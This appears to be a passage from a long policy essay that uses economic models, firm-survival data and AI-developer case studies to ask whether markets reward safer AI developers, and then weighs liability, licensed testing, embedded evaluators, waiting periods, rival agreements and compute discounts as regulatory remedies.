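3. In every period the worst-performing 10% of firms close. New firms replace them, and on average half of the new firms are skilled.

If luck follows a normal distribution, the share of skilled firms among the survivors keeps rising. If luck has a long tail, so that enormous strokes of luck are rare but not extremely rare, the share rises and then falls back towards half. In that case, firms that have lasted 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have lasted 20.

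This happens because firms need higher and higher performance to survive as the weakest ones leave. For a group of firms that starts out half skilled, the model implies the following shares of skilled firms among the survivors:

| Performance needed to survive | Skilled share, normal luck | Skilled share, long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 2 | 87% | 63% |
| 10 | over 99% | 53% |

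An unskilled firm needs luck above 10 to clear the highest bar, while a skilled firm needs luck above 9. Under the normal distribution, luck above 10 is thousands of times rarer than luck above 9. Under the long-tailed distribution used here, 3.2% of firms have luck above 10 and 3.5% have luck above 9, so skill makes little difference. The unskilled firms still in business have been extremely lucky. Skill has kept some firms with only moderate luck in business, but they start to fail as the bar keeps rising.

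The skilled share falls only if luck lasts. If firms draw new luck in every period, the share rises whatever the distribution, because each period is a separate test. It also never falls if firms only have to meet a fixed standard rather than beat one another. But Denrell and colleagues found the same rise and fall in simulations where new firms often copied survivors, and in others where firms grew or shrank but never closed.

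AI developers meet some of these conditions. They compete against one another, and early luck, such as a chatbot that becomes famous or a cheap long-term supply of chips, can help for years. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether their luck has a long tail.

An observer can at least ask how much of a developer's lead came from a single event. Success with several products, built by different teams in different years, is more like passing separate tests. Anyone looking for practices to copy might also learn more from moderately successful developers than from the leader. Even then, skill in this model means whatever raises performance, which may not include safety.

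Selection can also remove a good practice before its benefits appear. Denrell and colleagues describe a 2001 simulation by Denrell and March in which firms used one of two technologies. One had a fixed payoff, while the other started worse and improved with experience. The improving technology was better in the long run, but firms that used it tended to fail before it became profitable, so it became rarer.

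A new safety monitoring system could cost money and produce many false alarms at first, then become cheaper to run as staff learn to use it. Comparing developers' profits soon after some of them adopt the system would make it look like a mistake, but looking only at developers that survived for years would make it look too good. A fair comparison has to follow every developer that adopted it, including those that failed.

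### Deep pockets

A worse firm with more money can drive out a better one. Stiglitz gives the example of a firm whose managers are convinced that their bad product is superior. The firm undercuts a competitor with less money, and the competitor fails before the product's faults become clear.

Suppose a good developer spends 10 to serve each customer and a worse one spends 12, but the worse one charges 8 because it expects to win the market. The good developer has to match that price. If each serves five customers a quarter, the good developer loses 10 a quarter and the worse one loses 20. The good developer has reserves of 20 and fails after two quarters, while the worse one has reserves of 100 and could have lasted five.

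Stiglitz points out that with perfect information, the owners of the bad firm would give up, and lenders would support the good firm until that happened. In practice, entrepreneurs are often too optimistic and lenders can't tell who is right. An AI developer that is too optimistic about its model may also be too optimistic about its safeguards.

Government rescues can have a similar effect. Stiglitz argues that some firms expand because they are more willing to rely on a bailout, without being any better at judging risk. A developer that expects the government to save it can take risks that would ruin its rivals if they took them.

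An outsider can check whether a developer sells below cost and who covers the losses. xAI, for example, belongs to SpaceX, so its survival depends partly on how long SpaceX is willing to fund it. Its survival is therefore weak evidence that customers prefer its models.

Reserves can matter more than profits for survival, even when no firm is overconfident. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, showed that a firm that maximises the expected value of its payouts to investors is virtually certain to fail eventually. Each extra dollar of reserves is worth less to the firm than the last, so it pays out anything above a certain ceiling. Sooner or later, a long enough run of losses uses up the reserves it kept.

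Suppose a firm starts with reserves of 5 and fails if they reach zero. Each year, after paying a regular dividend, it has a 60% chance of adding 1 to its reserves and otherwise loses 1. If it keeps all its gains, its chance of ever failing is 13%. If it pays out everything above 5 as an extra dividend, it is certain to fail eventually.

In Dutta and Radner's model, firms that pay out less than they earn on average have some chance of surviving forever. If entrants are varied enough, practically all the firms left after a very long time will not have maximised profits, which is the opposite of what Friedman's argument implies.

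The result shows that a firm can outlast its rivals by keeping more money, even if it serves its investors less well. But the qualification "a very long time" matters. The firm that pays out the extra dividends in the example still lasts about 74 years on average, so the result doesn't predict which AI developers will fail this decade.

The model also covers how such firms raise money. If a firm's business could earn more than investors demand, its managers can give up some of the profit and still attract capital. An AI developer could spend that profit on safety or waste it. Dutta and Radner acknowledge that takeovers might change their results. For example, a buyer could take over a developer that spends its surplus on safety and stop the spending.

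Competition among investors can solve the problem by ruining those who back bad firms. Blume and Easley explain that this happens if investors can trade every risk and are equally patient, because those with accurate expectations end up with all the wealth. If investors can't trade every risk, optimists may push prices so high that better-informed investors decide to save less. The better-informed investors can then disappear from the market while the optimists remain.

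### When good firms all make the same choice

Firms that choose well can fail together because they choose alike. Kuhle (2015), in *Darwinian Adverse Selection*, compares them to passengers choosing between a well-maintained ferry and a leaking one. Every rational passenger boards the sound ferry, while less rational passengers may board either. If the sound ferry happens to sink and the leaking one doesn't, all the survivors are people who chose badly.

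Suppose the better choice works out 90% of the time, and the worse choice works out only when the better one fails. After ten rounds, the firms that always made the better choice have a 35% chance of all still being in business and a 65% chance of all being gone. A firm that chose at random each time has only a 0.1% chance of lasting that long. But if enough firms choose at random, a few will survive whatever happens.

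This is a reason for caution about judging firms by whether they survive a single shock, although the better choice is still much better for each individual firm. If several careful AI developers rely on the same test and the test has a flaw, all of them could have an accident at once, while a careless developer that happened to use another method might escape. An observer could recognise such a case by comparing the developers' records from before the shock and checking whether those that failed had one method in common.

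### Weak selection in ordinary markets

Selection can be weak even without these problems. *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) followed American firms from their founding in 2004 until 2011, analysing the growth of 863 firms and the survival of 980. Most were very small, typically with about two employees.

They measured each firm's labour productivity and profitability relative to other firms in its industry, and estimated how much of the variation in growth and closures each measure explained:

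| | Labour productivity | Profitability |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in growth | 19–21% | about 1.4% |
| Variation in closures | about 6% | about 0.8% |

Together, the year, industry and state in which a firm operated explained about 42% of the variation in closures, far more than its productivity and profitability did.

Almost all of productivity's effect on growth came from firms becoming more or less productive. Firms that were already more productive hardly grew faster than the rest, and differences in average productivity explained only about 0.1% of the variation in growth. (The paper's text gives 0.8%, but its tables show the lower figure.) Even the effect of changes in productivity may be exaggerated, because a firm that sells more with the same staff automatically looks more productive.

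The level of productivity mattered only modestly for closures. In a given year, 9.1% of firms in the least productive fifth closed, compared with 4.3% in the most productive fifth, and about 29% of closures came from the two most productive fifths. Surviving one year therefore multiplies the odds that a firm belongs to the top fifth rather than the bottom one by only about 1.05. If firms never moved between fifths, it would take about 44 years of survival to multiply those odds by ten.

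Selection for productivity was weaker in high-tech industries, where productivity explained about 11% of the variation in growth, compared with 20% elsewhere. It was also somewhat weaker in industries dominated by a few large firms. Frontier AI is both high-tech and concentrated. Dosi and colleagues suggest that innovative work often takes a long time to pay off, and that outside finance may keep the firms doing it going in the meantime.

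These results are about new firms, most of them far smaller than any AI developer, and the researchers present them as associations. But if markets select only weakly for productivity, they will probably select even more weakly for safety practices that mostly benefit outsiders.

Dosi and colleagues didn't count mergers or sales as closures, because firms that merged or were sold were more likely to be successful. That choice would matter a lot in AI, where larger companies often absorb struggling developers.

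### How AI developers have ended

Inflection AI is the clearest example. Mustafa Suleyman, Reid Hoffman and Karén Simonyan founded it in March 2022. The Hindu reports that it raised $225 million that year and $1.3 billion in June 2023, with Microsoft and Nvidia among the investors. It planned to spend most of the $1.3 billion on a new model for its chatbot, Pi, using about three times the computing power used to train GPT-4.

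In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 employees. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million* (2024) reported that the payment was mostly for a licence to Inflection's software. According to The Decoder, the licence cost $620 million, and another $30 million settled legal claims over the hiring. Microsoft did not formally buy the company. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* explains that Inflection remained independent and switched from serving consumers to serving large companies.

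Safety doesn't seem to have decided Inflection's fate. The Decoder judged that Inflection's models could not compete with OpenAI's and Google's. Inflection promised at the White House in July 2023 to adopt transparency and security measures, but OpenAI, Google and Microsoft made the same commitments, so the promise can hardly explain why Inflection fell behind them.

Most of the staff moved to Microsoft and presumably took their knowledge of safety work with them, though their old employer's procedures did not automatically transfer. Microsoft had made the same White House commitments as their old employer, but this doesn't show whether their next models received more testing or less.

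Investors also avoided most of the losses that usually come from backing a losing competitor. Mascarenhas and Holmes reported in *Microsoft-backed Inflection Arranges Unusual Payout for Startup's Investors* that the deal left Inflection "a shell of its former self", but that the company had told investors they would recover all their money. If investors expect such rescues, they have less reason to distinguish good developers from bad ones.

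Two other American start-ups made similar deals in 2024. Amazon hired the chief executive and several other employees of Adept, which was building AI agents, and licensed its technology. Google hired the two founders of the chatbot company Character.AI and licensed its models. Both start-ups gave commercial reasons for the deals and stayed in business.

Character.AI's case also shows that evidence about safety can arrive late. In October 2024, about two months after the Google deal, a mother sued the company, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to her teenage son's suicide. The founders had left for Google by then.

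Other developers survived by changing what they did. Stability AI, known for its image models, ran into financial trouble and continued under new management with money from new investors. In China, 01.AI stopped training the largest models to focus on business applications, while Baichuan turned towards medicine. The main pressure in these cases seems to have been the cost of competing.

A researcher who counted only companies would record all six as survivors, although most had stopped competing to build the most capable general models. The researcher would learn more by tracking the models, customers and staff, and by recording for each deal who now approves releases, how long testing takes, whether the safety staff moved with everyone else, and whether the buyer accepted the seller's published commitments.

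Takeovers can change the industry's average safety even if no customer switches developers. Suppose a lab with a tenth of the market tests its models for six months, and a buyer that tests for two months takes it over and applies the buyer's procedures. The industry's average testing time, weighted by market share, falls by 0.4 months. The buyer may have wanted the lab for its researchers and never considered its testing.

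### A harm that leaves no later round

Market selection works only if competition continues after some firms fail. In Alchian's example, drivers on the wrong road run out of petrol while the others drive on. A large enough AI catastrophe would stop careful developers as well as careless ones.

Suppose four careful developers each have a 0.01% chance a year of causing a catastrophe that ends the industry, and a careless one has a 1% chance. The combined risk is about 1.04% a year, or 41% over 50 years, and the careless developer accounts for 96% of the annual figure, whatever its market share. Until the catastrophe happens, all five have the same clean record, and afterwards there is no market left in which customers could switch to a safer developer.

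Waiting for more evidence doesn't help. With yearly chances this far apart, it would take about 231 years without the catastrophe to raise the odds that a given developer is careful by a factor of ten. The chance of going that long without it is only about 9%.

Few accidents are of this kind. Even after the Bhopal gas leak, insurers, legislators and customers could still change how they treated chemical companies. Anyone who thinks AI could never do more damage than Bhopal did can set the limiting case aside, but the problem of rare accidents would remain.

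Any correction for a harm that would end market selection has to come before the harm occurs. Smaller accidents with the same causes could provide a warning, but a developer could fix the faults that customers notice and leave the most dangerous one in place.

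## Choosing rules that change what the market rewards

Liability makes carelessness more expensive, and requiring models to pass a test before release makes it less useful. Liability applies only after a model has harmed someone, so it can't deter an accident so destructive that no court would remain to award damages. But it does give developers a reason to prevent smaller accidents, and it doesn't require officials to judge a model in advance.

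### Liability and insurance

A developer that pays for none of the harm its models cause will tend to release them too early. If it pays for all of the harm, it may release them too late, because customers get much of the benefit and the developer counts only its own profit. Choi and colleagues show that the interests of society and of a developer with no rivals line up only when

(D − L) / L = CS / π

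Here D is the harm an unsafe model does to society, and L is the part the developer pays for. CS is consumer surplus, the amount customers would have paid for a safe model beyond its price, and π is the developer's profit. So the developer should bear the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit.

Suppose a safe model earns the developer 1 and gives its customers 3, while an unsafe one does harm of 40. The developer gets a quarter of the benefit, so it should pay a quarter of the harm, which is 10. The developer and society then both gain from releasing a model if the chance that it is unsafe is below 1 in 11. If the developer had to pay the full 40, it would hold back any model with a risk above 1 in 41.

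The limit on what a developer can pay also matters less under this condition. A company worth $1.42 trillion, as Anthropic was at the end of November 2026, could pay for a quarter of the harm from an accident costing up to about $5.7 trillion, though the victims would recover only that quarter of their losses.

When developers compete, the right level of liability isn't enough, because each can still gain by deploying before its rivals. Choi and colleagues conclude that policymakers would also have to shrink the first-mover advantage and make rival systems less alike. They doubt that policymakers have good ways of doing either, and see this as a reason for direct regulation. They also cite Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), who find that taxing developers for expected harm is inadequate because regulators can't observe what developers believe about the risks, and who propose separate rules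 for experiments and for public release.

Liability favours developers that can prevent accidents cheaply, but also those with too few assets to pay for the harm they cause. Compulsory insurance could remove the second group's advantage. In the earlier example of the $40 million security measure, an insurer that based premiums on expected losses would charge the developer $100 million a year less for adopting it, so the measure would pay for itself. This works only if insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones, but they have few accidents to learn from.

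Thezvi quotes Amodei as wanting any new law to leave existing liability in place, with responsibility "apportioned based on fault". A developer that obeyed every regulation but failed to take reasonable care would still have to pay. Courts would have to decide what reasonable care means for a technology with few precedents.

### The White House accord and the November proposals

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms at length. Each company undertakes to:

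- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they don't hack other systems
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them
- appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary, though its text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Two companies could both comply while running very different tests, so customers could learn little from compliance about which company is safer. The accord goes further than the chemical industry's Responsible Care originally did, since members of that programme assessed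 themselves, but it has no penalty for a company that ignores its auditor.

Amodei went further on 30 November, proposing five principles for legislation:

1. Risk assessments. A developer would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
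3. Embedded evaluators. Each developer would give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has.
4. A speed limit. A developer would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. Pacing. The government could block models that reach set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the rules Anthropic's CEO proposed would cover companies with models at or near the frontier. They would set a national minimum that states could exceed in most areas.

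Thezvi supports the risk assessments but doubts a legislator could write a requirement that an unwilling developer couldn't game. Anthropic itself wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a separate one as its real policy.

OpenAI published its own proposal within hours. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, OpenAI and its president Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), these limits could rise over time, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The company said it had paused training of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards. Shared standards would reduce the competitive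 disadvantage of pausing.

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely next words, so lower is better. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports several problems with this measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between developers and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model more capable without crossing a threshold. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code.

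Both proposals would require safeguards to keep up with capabilities. They differ most on enforcement. Amodei would let the government block a model, while OpenAI leaves open who would enforce its limits. Altman called his proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

### Licensed auditors and how to pay them

Amodei had already called for mandatory outside testing in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He compared the tests to the inspections an aircraft must pass before it can fly.

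Compulsory testing helps developers that would have tested thoroughly anyway, because a careless rival can no longer reach customers sooner by skipping the tests. It depends on auditors who look hard for problems, and their effort depends partly on how they earn their money. Bova and colleagues model this problem for a market of private regulators:

1. The government requires every AI company to use a licensed private regulator, and pays the regulators.
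2. Each regulator chooses to be high-quality or low-quality. A high-quality regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, but its tools and staff reduce its profit by 1. A low-quality regulator catches nobody.
3. Companies see which kind of regulator they have and then act. They can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means safe only under a high-quality regulator.
4. Companies run the race that Han and colleagues modelled, for a prize worth 100 a round. Safety costs 1 a round, and skipping it makes a company one and a half times as fast, with a 60% risk of disaster. A company that its regulator catches has to slow to half the safe speed.
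5. There are 50 regulators and 50 companies, and each tends to copy whichever of its peers earn more.

Without regulators, unsafe behaviour spreads at this level of risk. Excluding ordinary revenue, an unsafe company facing one safe and one unsafe rival earns a total of 90 a round, while a safe company facing the same rivals earns 48. With high-quality regulators, the safe company's total rises to 88 and the unsafe company's falls below 70.

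Regulators invest in quality only if it pays. The table shows what a regulator earns per company when companies are conditionally safe and the government's payment is 1.2:

| When the government pays | High-quality regulator earns | Low-quality regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always (flat fee) | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Only when the regulator catches an unsafe company (bounty) | −1 | 0 |
| Always, but it takes the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe company (vigilant payment) | 0.2 | 0 |

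A flat fee pays regulators even if they do nothing. Bounties for catching unsafe companies fail despite looking more efficient, because companies behave safely under a good regulator, which then has nobody to catch. In the simulations, regulators on bounties stopped investing, and companies took the same risks as they would have without regulators.

Only the vigilant payment makes quality profitable, and only if it exceeds the extra cost of 1. Many regulators then invested in quality, and unsafe behaviour became less common. It didn't disappear, because once every company is always safe, a regulator can save money by lowering its quality without losing its fee, and unsafe companies can then return.

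Bova and colleagues find that a detection rate of about 60% works best in their model, because a higher rate makes companies act safely even when taking risks is worthwhile, judged by the companies' own earnings. If accidents also hurt outsiders, a higher rate would be better, and they accept that large outside harms justify more generous payments. They also find that when the size of the risk is uncertain, vigilant payments balance too much and too little safety better than direct government regulation does.

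The refund is the weak point because the model assumes the government always learns when a regulator has missed an unsafe company. If it learns this only a tenth of the time, the payment has to exceed 10 instead of 1 to make quality worthwhile. Serious accidents are so rare that a government waiting for them would seldom claim a refund. It would need to re-test a sample of models itself.

The model also assigns regulators to companies, a protection that Illinois's audits lack.

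Legislators would have to take several steps before compulsory tests could mean much. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that OpenAI published in June for listing requirements, such as tests for severe risks, without stating the earlier steps they depend on.

Officials will face disputed decisions even with good tests. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid such decisions, but he still prefers that the government make them. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Such a process might have spared Anthropic some of the uncertainty of the June block on Mythos and Fable.

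### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator can see what a test of a finished model misses, such as security, internal use of models and the reasons for a delay. This helps developers whose practices are better than outsiders can tell, and hurts those that look better in their published documents than they are.

One good inspection can provide as much evidence about a developer as decades of accident records. If an evaluator correctly classifies developers as careful or careless nine times in ten, a single report shifts the odds that a developer is careful ninefold. In the earlier example, a tenfold shift took about 113 years of clean accident records.

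Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has committed to do the same. Thezvi reports that neither developer is giving evaluators full employee access, partly because both want to protect their trade secrets. That reason is legitimate, but a developer with something to hide could give it too. An evaluator that depends on a developer's permission may also soften its reports to keep its access.

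A law could require developers to give evaluators access, protect trade secrets by penalizing leaks, and let evaluators publish their conclusions without the developer's approval. It could also forbid developers from dismissing an evaluator over an unwelcome finding.

### A waiting period before a model helps build the next

Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Its purpose is to stop AI models from building their own successors faster than people can study them. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security research.

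If every developer has to wait equally long, their order hardly changes. The waiting period benefits the developer that would have studied its model first anyway, because its rivals can no longer use that time to pull ahead. It therefore directly counters the research lead.

Lifland estimates how far each measure would push back two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work:

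| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days after every model improvement | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days after every model improvement | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. The first row assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. If it covered only large ones, a developer could avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

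By the same method, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Even so, it suggests that the delay that made headlines slows AI much less than a short mandatory waiting period for every new model would.

The rule is hard to enforce from outside because a developer uses its models on its own computers. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the exemption also depends on where Anthropic itself draws the line between safety and capability research. For example, work on making a model follow instructions more reliably could count as either. Evaluators embedded at a developer could check how it uses a new model if they had access to the developer's computing records.

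### Agreements between rivals and antitrust law

Developers could agree on testing times or waiting periods without a new law. Believable assurances could be enough in a race driven by fear of missing out, but penalties are needed in a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, any penalty above 10 that was certain to be imposed would make both developers wait.

American antitrust law makes even the assurances risky. It forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay model releases restricts supply, as a cartel does. A safety motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that the ban protected public safety.

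Amodei therefore wants an American waiver for talks about safety, but Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that no European authority can grant one. A waiver could cover testing, security and the pace of training but not prices or customers. A law that imposed the same limits on everyone would make a waiver unnecessary, since developers wouldn't have to agree on anything.

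An agreement suits developers that would rather wait than race, and it suits the leader most if it preserves the current ranking. It fails when a strong competitor stays out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, after its AI chief backed Amodei's call to slow down. Google did not break an agreement, because none existed.

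### Cheaper compute for safer developers

A government or cloud company could charge less for compute to developers that pass an outside safety review. The incentive could be very strong. A 10% discount on Anthropic's estimated third-quarter compute bill would be worth about $1.1 billion. Over a year, discounts of that size would total roughly a hundred times the $40 million yearly cost of the security measure.

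The discount would help careful developers that rent compute but do little for those that own their chips. A cloud company that invests in one developer might also review that developer too leniently.

Jensen and colleagues found that a moderate subsidy to a careful developer can push its rival to cut safety. A discount on compute that the rival can also earn is less likely to do this, because the rival would lose its chance at the discount if it cut safety. But if the safety standard for the discount is too hard for the rival to meet, the discount works like a subsidy to one developer.

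### Captured regulators and developers abroad

Strong powers over developers are useful only if the people who hold them act in the public interest. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who would hold these powers. According to Freedom Bunker, Le Pogam also expects the large developers to write the rules and shut out newcomers. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column in Hot Air, argues that the auditors would come from organisations with ties to Anthropic.

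The field is so small that conflicts of interest are a problem even if nobody acts in bad faith. Legislators could bar auditors with financial ties to any developer, pay the rest from a common fund, and assign them at random. They could also require published decisions and allow appeals. These rules would shrink an already small pool of experts, so the government would probably have to train its own.

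Developers abroad are a harder problem because American officials can't inspect them. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By Lifland's estimates, a 60- to 90-day waiting period would use up about two months of that lead before AI research becomes fully automated. The delay of up to five months at the later milestone could use up most of a six-month lead if Chinese developers didn't also wait.

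Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks careful development can make the risks very small, and he opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower progress, which only an international agreement could provide. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement, but would resume slowly if China refused. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently. A ban would remove the reward American developers are competing for, but it would need the same foreign cooperation as Lifland's slowdown.

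### Selection or adaptation

The instruments differ in whether they change which developers grow or what each developer does:

| Instrument | Effect on which developers grow | Effect on what developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Liability and insurance | Takes money from careless developers, mostly after accidents or through premiums | Rewards prevention, up to what the developer could lose |
| Licensed testing | Delays or blocks sales of unsafe models | Removes the advantage of skipping tests |
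| Embedded evaluators | Help customers, recruits and investors find careful developers, if reports are public | Make it harder to relax a practice in secret |
| Waiting period | Little among developers that obey it, but favours those outside the law | Gives all of them time to study new models |
| Agreement between rivals | Little among members, but favours outsiders | Lets members slow down together |
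| Compute discount | Lowers careful developers' costs | Gives the others a reason to qualify |

Selection is too slow to be the main protection against severe accidents. A careless developer that lost a fifth of its business every year would still have about a third left after five years, and its chance of causing a catastrophe might not have fallen at all. Liability, insurance and compute discounts are therefore better suited to frequent, moderate harms. For the worst risks, testing and waiting periods have the advantage of binding a careless developer immediately, whatever its market share. Outside evaluators would have to be in place first to check whether the developer had waited.
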